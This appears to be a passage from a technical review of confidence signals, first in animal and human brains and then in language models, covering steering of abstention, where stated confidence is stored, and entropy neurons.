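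Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, changed what mice could infer from a sound while keeping the reward for a correct response the same. The mice were trained to lick for water once an intermittent beep had become continuous. In some blocks of trials, chance beeps were rare, so a beep lasting 0.6 seconds almost certainly meant that the change had come. In others, such a beep arose by chance about half the time. Mice waited longer before licking when the beep was less reliable, and inactivating orbitofrontal cortex reduced this adjustment. The inactivation also increased licking unrelated to the sound. The result extends the link between orbitofrontal cortex and well-judged waiting to a new task, but the mice were tracking the reliability of a cue, not the accuracy of a choice they had already made.

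Human volunteers can state their confidence, so researchers don't have to infer it from waiting or betting, but they can usually reach the volunteers' brains only through the skull. In *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias* (2025), a weak current through the scalp lowered people's confidence in their perceptual judgements without a detectable effect on accuracy or speed. This change in the level of confidence is comparable to the shift in waiting after amygdala silencing. *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition* (2025) reports that alternating current over the very front of the brain changed how well people's confidence matched the difficulty of choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Conversely, in *Pharmacological Elevation of Catecholamine Levels Improves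 Perceptual Decisions, But Not Metacognitive Insight* (2024), a drug made people better at a perceptual task but no better at recognising when they were right. This shows that the two abilities can be separated, but not where in the brain either is located, because the drug acts throughout the brain.

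## The same view in language models: signals that control abstention and stated confidence

A language model that may decline a question is in much the same position as a monkey offered a sure reward. In 2026, a group led by Dharshan Kumaran at Google DeepMind applied the logic of the animal experiments to language models in two studies. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* is about abstention, the choice not to answer. In the other study, the group looked for the internal source of verbal confidence.

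### An abstention task in four phases

For the abstention study, the researchers turned 1,000 short factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They also tried Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

In phase 1 the models had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recorded two kinds of confidence in the chosen option. One was log-probability confidence, which they corrected by temperature scaling. This means dividing every logit by a constant $\tau$ before the softmax:

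$$C = \mathrm{softmax}(z/\tau).$$

They chose $\tau$ to minimize calibration error on a separate set of 1,000 questions. For Gemma, $\tau$ was 5.1, so the raw probabilities had been far too extreme. To measure the other kind, verbal confidence, they showed each model the question and its own answer in a separate run and had it rate that answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

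In phase 2 the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although they all had one. Phase 3 repeated this with steering, in Gemma only, because steering requires access to the model's internal activity. In phase 4 the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten.

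All four models abstained more often in phase 2 on questions where their phase 1 confidence had been low. In GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as the effect of a question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, and Gemma at about 38%. Confidence was the best of these predictors but not a very good one. On its own, it gave a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.11 for GPT-4o, where 0 means no predictive value.

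### Steering Gemma towards and away from answering

To build the steering vector, the researchers ran Gemma on other questions with the phase 2 prompt and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the answer. They ranked the trials by a margin, the confidence in the best real option minus the confidence in abstaining:

$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - C_5.$$

They used only trials that Gemma had answered correctly, so that the vector wouldn't just separate right answers from wrong ones. They selected 25 of the 75 trials with the highest margins and 25 of the 75 with the lowest, balancing the two groups so that each of the four options came up about equally often. The vector was the average activity of the high-margin group minus that of the low-margin group. They scaled it to 3% of the length of the residual stream at each layer, then multiplied it by a dose between 0.5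 and 2 in either direction, so the largest change was 6% of that length.

The researchers tested the vector on 500 new questions, adding it at one layer at a time. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Abstention fell steadily as the steering moved from low to high confidence (a correlation of −0.99).

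As the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on those questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The table shows this change per 100 questions. Its middle row covers all 1,000 phase 2 questions, so the abstention rate there differs slightly from the 28.2% above.

| Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 19.8 | 13.7 | 66.5 |
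| No steering | 41.6 | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 49.9 | 43.1 | 7.0 |

(The researchers also report an accuracy of 60.5% on 68.8% of questions answered for the unsteered model. Their own counts, in the table, imply 57.1% on 72.8%.)

Gemma answered about 60 more questions per 100 when steered to the high-confidence extreme than when steered to the low-confidence one. About 30 of these extra answers were right and 29 wrong. Compared with no steering, steering towards low confidence prevented 17.5 wrong answers per 100 questions but also lost 21.8 right ones. If abstaining is neither good nor harmful, this is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least 1.25 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

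The accuracy figures are also lower than a simple account of steering would predict. If steering lowered Gemma's confidence equally on every question, and Gemma abstained whenever its confidence fell below a fixed level, it would answer only the third of questions on which it was most confident. Its log-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.63. If the confidence of right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, accuracy on that third should be roughly 67%, but Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2%. Either steering changed which questions Gemma was most confident about, or Gemma's abstention depends partly on something other than this confidence.

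### Confidence or a preference for the fifth option

Steering might have changed Gemma's confidence, or it might have changed how readily Gemma abstains at a given level of confidence. The researchers used a mediation analysis to separate the two. This is a statistical method for estimating how much of the effect of one variable on another passes through a third. The first mediator was the change in the margin:

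$$M_1 = \Delta \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - \Delta C_5,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference from the unsteered run on the same question. The second was a change of policy. The researchers fitted one curve relating Gemma's highest confidence in a real option to its chance of abstaining without steering, and another curve with steering. $M_2$ was the gap between the curves at the confidence Gemma had on that trial. They then fitted

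$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{abstain}) = c'X + b_1 M_1 + b_2 M_2,$$

where $X$ is the signed dose and the logit is the logarithm of the odds.

Each unit of dose raised $M_1$ by about 0.11, and each unit of $M_1$ changed the log-odds of abstaining by −5.15. Multiplying the unrounded values gives an effect of −0.55 through confidence, which is 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82 per unit of dose. The same calculation for policy gives −0.22, or 26.2%. An effect of −0.32, or 39% of the total, remained after allowing for both mediators. The three shares add up to 132%, which is possible because, as the researchers point out, effects in a logistic regression don't have to sum to the total effect.

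A more serious problem lies in the first mediator. Gemma always gave its most probable option as its answer, so it abstained when its confidence in option 5 exceeded its confidence in every other option. If $m_0$ is the margin without steering, then under steering

$$\text{Gemma abstains} \iff m_0 + M_1 < 0.$$

The choice is therefore defined partly by $M_1$, the variable that is supposed to explain it. Any intervention that made Gemma switch between answering and abstaining would appear to work through "confidence", even if it only raised or lowered the logit of the token "5".

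The changes in confidence under steering are also inconclusive. As confidence in abstaining fell, confidence in the real options rose (a correlation of −0.89), but the probabilities have to add up to 1, so a fall in one raises the total for the rest. Without steering, Gemma's average confidence was 0.37 in its best real option and 0.25 in abstaining. Removing the abstain option (option 5) and changing nothing else would raise 0.37 to about 0.49.

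The steering vector has the same ambiguity. In the high-margin group, average confidence was 0.64 in the chosen answer and 0.12 in abstaining. In the low-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The groups' margins differed by 0.50, and 0.15 of that came from confidence in abstaining. The vector could mix a direction for confidence with one for choosing option 5, and either could have changed the abstention rate.

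When the researchers controlled for question difficulty, the share of the effect that went through confidence was 71.0%, or 70.5% when they measured difficulty by Gemma's own accuracy. This addresses the concern that steering might have a larger effect on easy questions, which might also lead to fewer abstentions, but it doesn't separate confidence from a preference for option 5.

### Confidence measured before abstention was possible

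The phase 1 measurements avoid this ambiguity because the models could not abstain in that phase. In Gemma, a 0.1 increase in phase 1 confidence was associated with 43% lower odds of abstaining in phase 2, after controlling for difficulty. Verbal confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models after accounting for log-probability confidence. This held in Gemma even though its verbal confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on these questions (AUROC of 0.53).

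The phase 4 results show why it matters when confidence is measured. GPT-4o's confidence in phase 1 correlated with abstention in phase 4 at −0.69, and the instructed threshold correlated with it at 0.63, so both seemed to contribute to the decision. When the researchers measured confidence during phase 4 itself, its correlation with abstention was −0.91, and the threshold seemed to have little separate influence. They conclude that confidence measured then already reflects the decision. The same concern applies to their mediation analysis, which uses confidence measured when the model could abstain.

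Phase 4 was also an intervention, but on the rule rather than the signal. Models abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, but they didn't apply it literally. With 80% confidence, Gemma was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was 53.5%, although the instructions implied that it should answer at any threshold below 80%. GPT-4o was even more cautious, reaching the same point at a threshold of about 46%. The first wording of the instructions had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. The results therefore show that Gemma can combine its confidence with a threshold, but they are weaker evidence of how it behaves under ordinary prompts.

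Earlier confidence predicts abstention, but this is still a correlation, and another signal predicts abstention too. Gemma's activity just before its answer in phase 1 predicted abstention in phase 2 with an AUROC of 0.77, even after the researchers removed what both confidence measures could explain. Allowing for the probabilities of all four options hardly reduced this. The remaining information about correctness predicted abstention no better than chance, so the extra signal was not hidden knowledge of whether the answer was right. The researchers leave open what it is, but a vector built from similar activity could contain it.

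In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Gemma 4 31B first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. It later saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, knowing that a fictitious user would then see it, or to reply "I don't know". Steering along a direction specific to verbal confidence, derived from activity in the first stage, shifted this choice. Because the first stage offered no way to abstain, a preference for an abstention option is a much less likely explanation of the shift.

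However, the same experiments raise doubts about whether verbal confidence is an estimate of being right. Kumaran compared how well it predicted the two outcomes:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

Across four models that answer without reasoning first and two sets of questions, the gap for ratings on the ten-step scale was between 0.05 and 0.26. For log-probability confidence, it was near zero or negative in seven of the eight cases. A positive gap could arise even if verbal confidence were purely an estimate of correctness, because a model that abstained whenever this estimate fell below a cut-off would abstain predictably even if the estimate were poor. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that log-probability confidence could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, but it predicted correctness little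 better than chance. This test assumes that log-probability confidence is a good proxy for the model's evidence about the answer. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mainly reflects a readiness to commit.

The animal experiments suggest a stricter standard for the steering results. Silencing rats' orbitofrontal cortex weakened the link between waiting and accuracy, whereas silencing the amygdala changed the average wait but left that link intact. Steering Gemma changed its abstention rate by 59.5 percentage points but the accuracy of its answers by only 5.5 points, so the effect looks more like a change in overall willingness to answer. The result shows that an internal signal controls abstention, but not that Gemma uses this signal to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

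### Stated confidence and the newline after the answer

In the second study, Kumaran and colleagues asked when a model computes the confidence it states. It might compute this only when prompted for it, by going back over the question and the answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result, and retrieve it when prompted.

The main tests used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The prompt showed a question and Gemma's earlier answer, followed by a newline, instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes, and a final colon after which Gemma named the class. The newline comes before the instructions, so activity there can't depend on them. If that activity contains a confidence signal that Gemma later uses, the model must have evaluated the answer before the request. However, the opening line of the prompt mentioned an answer the model had provided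 before, which may hint that an evaluation is coming.

Kumaran and colleagues made a steering vector by subtracting the average activity on 25 trials rated "No chance" from the average on 25 trials rated "Almost certain". Gemma had answered correctly on all 50. They scaled the vector to 3% of the length of the residual stream, as in the abstention study, but mainly used doses of 2 and 5. Adding the vector at the newline raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. One would expect this order if Gemma stores confidence at the newline and retrieves it at the colon.

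The same treatment had no effect at the next token, immediately after the newline. A probe could decode verbal confidence from activity at both tokens, so decoding alone would not have revealed this difference.

To test whether the newline alone could restore confidence, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's word vectors with averages from other trials. This hid the answer from Gemma, and its stated confidence fell to the lowest class on questions where it had been confident. Restoring the original activity only at the newline, at layer 25, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none (−1.4%).

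Kumaran and colleagues used mean ablation to test whether the newline was necessary for Gemma's confidence ratings. Replacing the newline's activity with an average over high-confidence and low-confidence trials partly disrupted the ratings, most of all at layer 25, while the same replacement at the next token had no effect. The average lies midway along the confidence direction, but they caution that it need not represent medium confidence, just as averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" need not give "mediocre". They interpret the disruption as a loss of trial-specific information.

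The stored signal also contained information beyond the answer's log-probabilities. Six summaries of these probabilities, such as their average and lowest value, together accounted for only 10% of the variance in verbal confidence, and activity at the newline accounted for a further 38%. This result and the failure of steering at the colon before the answer both favour a second-order account. In the abstention study, steering just before the response did change abstention a great deal, but abstaining was one of the possible responses, so the signals that mattered there were those that selected a response.

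### Swaps between questions

Restoring or removing the newline's activity affects all the information in that activity, including any about the answer. Steering is more selective but relies on an average over 50 trials. Kumaran and colleagues therefore swapped the newline's activity between questions. For high-confidence questions, they used activity from either a low-confidence or a high-confidence donor question, and they did the same for low-confidence questions.

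The same-confidence swaps were the control. If the newline mainly stores facts about the answer, such as that it names a river, putting those facts into a question about a painter should disrupt Gemma's processing about equally whatever the donor's confidence. To make the comparison fair, Kumaran and colleagues used the same 400 high-confidence questions with both kinds of donor, and did likewise for low-confidence questions. They also matched donors and recipients for length.

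Stated confidence fell when a high-confidence question received activations from a low-confidence one, and rose in the reverse case. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between questions of similar confidence. The effect peaked at layer 26 and was absent at the next token. The earlier results are therefore unlikely to have come only from disturbing the content of the answer.

The swap doesn't fully isolate confidence. Gemma is right more often when its confidence is high, and those questions may also be on more familiar topics. A swap could therefore transfer a signal that the answer is right or that the topic is familiar, which Gemma then converts into a rating at the final colon. The steering vector provides some evidence against the first possibility because it came only from correct answers. The swap result was also weaker on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions where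 Gemma gave mostly high ratings. Only high-confidence donors showed a trend in the expected direction there, and it wasn't statistically significant.

### The check on natural activity

Kumaran and colleagues checked whether their interventions had put Gemma into a state it never normally enters. They compared its activity vectors before and after each intervention, using the cosine between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and the ratio of their lengths. They then compared both measures with the differences between 3,000 ordinary trials at the same token.

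They report that all interventions stayed within the natural range, but by their own figures, the stronger steering dose did not. At the newline, 90% of pairs of ordinary trials had a cosine between 0.998 and 1.000. Steering at a dose of 2 gave 0.999, which is within this range, but a dose of 5 gave 0.992 or 0.994, depending on the direction of the push. The stronger dose therefore turned the activity by 6 or 7 degrees, while a cosine of 0.998 corresponds to less than 4. The lengths did stay within the natural range, though only just. The main finding still holds because weaker doses, including a dose of 1, also changed stated confidence.

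The cosine is also an insensitive measure here, because activity at this newline is so similar across trials that nearly any two have a cosine close to 1, whatever the model's confidence. A push could move activity far outside its usual range along the confidence direction and hardly change the cosine. Comparing the push with the natural spread along that direction would be a stricter check.

Kumaran and colleagues point out that the same steering moved activity at the next token just as far from normal without affecting confidence. This rules out the idea that steering of this size changes the rating wherever in the prompt it is applied. It is weaker evidence that steering at the newline was harmless, because unusual activity at a token will not disrupt a model that attends little to that token.

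### Blocking the path from the newline to the rating

If Gemma stores confidence at the newline, attention heads have to carry that information to the final colon. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues set selected attention weights to zero and counted how often the first token of the stated confidence changed.

With the original prompt, stopping the final colon from attending to the newline had no more effect than a control. This result does not rule out the stored signal, because the signal could still reach the colon indirectly. More than a hundred tokens of instructions separate the newline from the colon, and each of them can attend to the newline. One of these tokens could copy the confidence signal, and the colon could then read the copy.

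Kumaran and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they kept the long prompt but stopped every later token from attending to the newline, which also blocked the indirect paths. This changed the rating in 20% of cases. Second, they wrote a much shorter prompt that asked for a confidence from 0 to 9 after the newline. With few tokens left to carry a copy, blocking the direct path alone changed the rating in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% when they blocked attention to the token after the newline. The effect was strongest at layers 30 to 36. The two prompts also used different rating scales, but the long-prompt result supports the same explanation.

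Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and the answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than the control. Gemma therefore doesn't seem to compute its confidence from scratch at the colon. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer at layers 22 to 28 changed about 20% of ratings. The order of the layers suggests that information moves from the answer to the newline, and later from the newline to the colon.

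In the long prompt, Kumaran and colleagues also stopped all later tokens from attending to any part of the answer, and 70% of ratings changed. When they left open only the path from the answer to the newline, 40% changed. The newline can pass on much, but not all, of the information Gemma uses for its ratings. The short prompt supports a similar conclusion, since nearly four in five ratings stayed the same without the direct path. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute, and that blocking attention at some layers can't remove information already transferred in earlier layers.

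The detours also complicate the finding about the neighbouring token, which is in the stretch of text that, on this explanation, can carry copies of the confidence signal to the colon. If Gemma uses many copies together, changing one may have no effect. The result shows that this token's activity has no measurable effect by itself, but Gemma may still use the confidence information there.

In separate work, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026, *Wired for Overconfidence*) studied how two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, produce confidence ratings at the last token of the prompt. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced its answer with the right one, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. For the main analysis, they kept the cases in which this change made the model less confident. They measured the gap between the average logits of high ratings,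 such as 90, and low ratings, such as 10, and traced which connections in the network produced it.

Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 1% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of this gap. Most of the components that mattered were in the middle and late layers, which fits the late effects at Gemma's final colon. Zhao and colleagues looked only at the last token, so they didn't test whether the models had stored confidence earlier. They also selected cases in which the model preferred its own wrong answer to the right one, so the connections they found may be specific to overconfidence.

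### The same token in error detection

A confidence signal is more convincing if it affects more than one behaviour, as Masset and colleagues argued for rats. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether the newline also matters when Gemma judges its own answers. After answering a trivia question, Gemma was shown its answer again and replied "Y" or "N" to whether it was correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, log-probabilities did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48), but verbal confidence did (0.74).

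The researchers measured error detection by

$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers accepted}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A value of 0 means that Gemma accepts right and wrong answers equally often. In the 1,000 trials used for the interventions, $d'$ was 1.17. Replacing the word vectors of the answer with averages lowered it to 0.09. Restoring the newline's activity at layer 30 brought it back to 0.89, a recovery of 74%. Restoring the next token brought back nothing, though probes could predict Gemma's verdict from that token too.

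By contrast, ablating the newline alone changed $d'$ by no more than 0.06 at any layer. Ablating only the last answer token lowered $d'$ substantially in earlier layers, but at layer 27 it left $d'$ at 0.82. With both tokens ablated at layer 27, $d'$ fell to 0.31. Ablating the newline therefore lowered $d'$ by about 0.5, but only when the last answer token was also ablated. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the two tokens carry overlapping information and that either can partly substitute for the other. They found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B.

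This experiment shows that the newline token matters for error detection, but not that it matters because it carries confidence. The newline may also store the answer, so restoring it could let Gemma evaluate the answer from scratch. In the study of verbal confidence, swaps and steering helped rule out this possibility. Similar swaps during error detection, with donors whose answers Gemma had accepted or rejected, would show whether Gemma's verdict changes to match the donor's.

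Overlapping information may also explain a null result in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers. Kumaran and colleagues found that restoring the newline after its answer recovered much of the lost confidence and swaps shifted its ratings, but ablating the newline had no effect. They suggest that confidence information can also reach the final colon from the reasoning text, because probes could decode confidence there, especially near the end. Decoding alone can't establish this, as the results for the token after the newline showed in Gemma. Ablating the newline together with the end of the reasoning text would test their explanation directly.

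## Neurons that set how sharp a model's predictions are

The experiments on Gemma concern confidence that a model states or acts on. Researchers know more precisely how some neurons control log-probability confidence. These neurons are in the last MLP and can make the probabilities of all possible next tokens more even while hardly changing their ranking. Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons after finding that increasing their activity changed the output's entropy more than increasing other neurons' activity did. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, then worked out how these neurons change the entropy.

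The neurons had looked odd because their output vectors are unusually long but hardly favour any token over another. Training usually penalises large weights, so a long vector that did nothing should have shrunk.

### From a longer vector to lower confidence

Let $h$ be the residual stream after the last layer without the neuron's contribution. The neuron adds $nw$, where $n$ is its activity and $w$ its output vector. With $s$ for the spread by which the final normalisation divides, and $W_U$ for the matrix that produces the logits (the unembedding), the logits without and with the neuron are, leaving out the normalisation's learned constants,

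$$z = \frac{W_U\,h}{s(h)}, \qquad z' = \frac{W_U\,(h + nw)}{s(h + nw)} \approx \frac{s(h)}{s(h+nw)}\,z.$$

Entropy neurons write into directions that $W_U$ almost ignores, so $W_U w$ is close to zero and the numerator hardly changes. The spread does change, because it depends on every direction in the stream. The normalisation therefore divides by a larger number, and all the logits shrink by the same factor. (The offset $\beta$ doesn't shrink with them, so the scaling is not exact in models that have one.)

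The vector has to be long to have much effect. If it is at right angles to the rest of the stream, the lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem, and the divisor grows by a factor of

$$\frac{s(h+nw)}{s(h)} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{n^2\lVert w\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}}.$$

A contribution equal in length to the rest of the stream divides the logits by only 1.41, and halving them takes a contribution 1.73 times that length. A contribution pointing against what other components have written in the ignored directions would shorten the stream and make the model more confident.

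Suppose a model is choosing between three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0, and an entropy neuron doubles the divisor.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 86.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
| B | 2 | 11.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |

The order stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) proves that entropy always moves this way. If $\beta$ now stands for a number that multiplies every logit, then

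$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z),$$

where the variance weights each logit by its token's current probability. Entropy therefore falls as $\beta$ grows and rises as it shrinks, unless all the logits are equal. The result holds for a single prediction. In a two-token example in the same paper, sharpening both predictions can raise the average entropy of the second token, because it changes which first token the model tends to choose.

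This is the same operation as the temperature scaling in the abstention study, except that it happens inside the model and the divisor can differ from token to token. It also affects the training loss, which is $-\log p$ for the token that comes next. Flattening raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 if token A comes next, and lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if C does. So it raises the loss slightly when the model is right but lowers it much more when the model is confidently wrong. If the next token were always A or C, flattening would lower the average loss whenever C came next more than 13% of the time.

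### Ablation with the divisor frozen and free

Stolfo and colleagues first tested this explanation in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They replaced the activity of six entropy neurons, one at a time, with its average and measured the absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the total effect by letting the normalisation recompute its divisor after each replacement, and the direct effect by holding the divisor at its original value. The two effects hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but the total effect was much larger for the entropy neurons. For some of these, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

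They then looked for the ignored directions using a singular value decomposition of $W_U$, which sorts the directions of the residual stream by how strongly they affect the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the effect drops almost to zero for roughly the last dozen of 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these.

The researchers found the same kind of neuron in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. About 80% of the neurons' effect went through the divisor in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% did in Pythia and Gemma. One possible reason for the difference is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The researchers compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout, and the unembedding of the version with dropout responded less to its weakest directions.

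Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the proposed route by replacing the changing divisor in GPT-2 models with a constant, then briefly retrained the models to adapt. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version with a constant divisor. Retraining explains part of this difference, since the effect also weakened, though it did not disappear, in a control model that had the same amount of retraining and kept its normalisation.

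That model was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. Its calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints 0.019 as 0.0019, but gives an interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of the entropy neurons fully explains these changes, because other components may also work less well when the length of the stream varies.

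### What direct attribution misses

Researchers often measure a component's importance by direct logit attribution. They multiply the component's output $c$ by the unembedding and keep the divisor from the original run:

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{W_U\,c}{s(h)}.$$

For an entropy neuron, this is close to zero for every token, because $W_U$ maps the neuron's output to nearly zero and the method holds the divisor fixed. A researcher who used this method to look for components that control confidence would rank entropy neurons near the bottom.

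The error is large for ordinary components too. Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the effect of subtracting each attention head's output before the final normalisation. In GPT-2 Small, the two measures differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect. In the version with a constant divisor, they agreed exactly. The changing divisor is also one source of self-repair after an ablation.

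### Token frequency neurons

Some last-layer neurons change confidence through the logits themselves. When a model has little to go on, it can fall back on predicting tokens in proportion to how common they are. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, Stolfo and colleagues found that the model's predictions were closer to the overall token frequencies when their entropy was higher. They then identified neurons that shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency $f_i$:

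$$z'_i = z_i + k\,(\log f_i - m).$$

Here $m$ is the average of $\log f_i$ over the vocabulary, and $k$ sets the size and sign of the shift. If one token is 100 times as common as another, a $k$ of 0.1 changes the gap between their logits by 0.46. Unlike a larger divisor, this shift can change which token ranks first.

To measure how much of a neuron's effect came from changing the logits along the frequency direction, the researchers ablated the neuron and then restored the logits' component along that direction to its original size. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, this change accounted for around 60% of the effect in the clearest cases.

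One of these neurons in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens. The researchers explain that the model predicts common tokens too often on average, so suppressing them moves its output towards the true token frequencies and makes it less confident. In repeated text, however, ablating the same neuron raised the entropy, so there the neuron had been making the model more confident.

Later work has mostly studied the link with token frequency. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) describes last-layer neurons that are unusually important for predicting rare tokens, and how they emerge during training. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) uses ablation to look for such neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes.

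### Repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues used repeated text to study what activates entropy neurons. Induction heads help models continue repeated text. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. The researchers ran GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each followed by a copy of itself. During the second copy, the model's entropy and loss dropped, and the activity of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

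Neuron 2378 in the last layer had the largest effect. When the researchers capped its activity at its average from the first copy, entropy during the second copy fell by up to a further 70%. Capping it lowered entropy by up to 20% on repeated six-token phrases in ordinary web text. This means the neuron was limiting the rise in confidence that repetition produces. Capping two of the other entropy neurons slightly raised entropy, so not every entropy neuron lowers confidence here.

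Another neuron, number 2870, fires strongly only in the first few tokens of a repetition, when copying is riskier. For example, after a text has mentioned "Mr. Smith", a second "Mr." may introduce someone else.

The researchers then disabled induction heads by making them attend only to the first token of the text. Disabling the most important one cut the average activity of neuron 2378 from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced this head's output with its average over the second copies, the activity stayed at about 8. The average keeps any general sign that text is repeating but loses information about which token comes next, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to the repetition itself. But supplying the same average during the first copy had little effect, so other components must contribute too.

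The heads' direct contribution to most of the entropy neurons was often negative, even though disabling the heads lowered the neurons' activity, so components between the heads and the neurons must convert the signal. Analyzing only direct contributions would have given the wrong sign for the heads' influence.

*INTRYGUE* (2026) finds the same association, with most entropy neurons more active when induction heads are. It also extends the ablations to question answering, which Stolfo and colleagues did not test. Ablating the top 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer hardly changed it.

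### Effects on answers and calibration

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Copying Modulation* that ablating entropy neurons sometimes changes a model's most probable token, which could not happen if these neurons only rescaled the logits. They gave models a false statement followed by a prompt to repeat it, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". When they ablated 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the truth nor the false statement switched to copying the prompt, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Only 0.4% of true answers switched, compared with 0.2% for the random sets.

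These changes are rare, but rescaling alone can't produce them, so they must come from the part of the neurons' output that directly affects the logits through the unembedding, or from constants such as $\beta$ that don't shrink with the rest. Tighidet and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B whose output vectors were shorter than those of other neurons, so unusual length is not a reliable way to recognise them.

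In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) argue that calibration doesn't depend on the last step alone. They applied Phi-2's unembedding to the residual stream after each layer to see what the model would have predicted at that point. On multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy levelled off around layer 26. Calibration error kept rising until about layer 28, then fell over the last few layers.

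They also deleted from the unembedding the 5–15% of directions to which it responds most weakly, and found only small, inconsistent changes in calibration. This is weak evidence against entropy neurons, because those neurons write to directions that already have little effect through the unembedding. Their output still increases the norm of the residual stream after the deletion, so the normalisation still divides by a larger number. Testing the mechanism would require removing that output before the normalisation.

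Joshi and colleagues improved Phi-2's calibration without reducing its accuracy by steering along the average direction in which its last three layers change the residual stream. This direction lies mostly outside the space that the unembedding ignores, so it may reflect a separate mechanism. But adding any vector at right angles to the stream also lengthens it, so steering with random vectors of the same length would be a useful control. The method did not carry over to Mistral or LLaMA-2.

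Training a base model further to make it a useful assistant often changes its confidence. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared Llama and Mistral models before and after this training and found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar output weights. They conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence. But they compared only the neurons' weights, and a neuron whose output weights stay the same may still fire more or less often after training.

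### Whether the neurons respond to likely errors

Nobody has shown that entropy neurons receive an estimate of whether the model's prediction is right. The closest evidence comes from Stolfo and colleagues, who found that neuron 2378 slightly raised the loss on correct predictions and prevented large losses on confidently wrong ones. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had a similar effect. But a neuron that flattened every prediction equally would produce the same pattern. The three-token example does so with a divisor that is the same whether the model is right or wrong.

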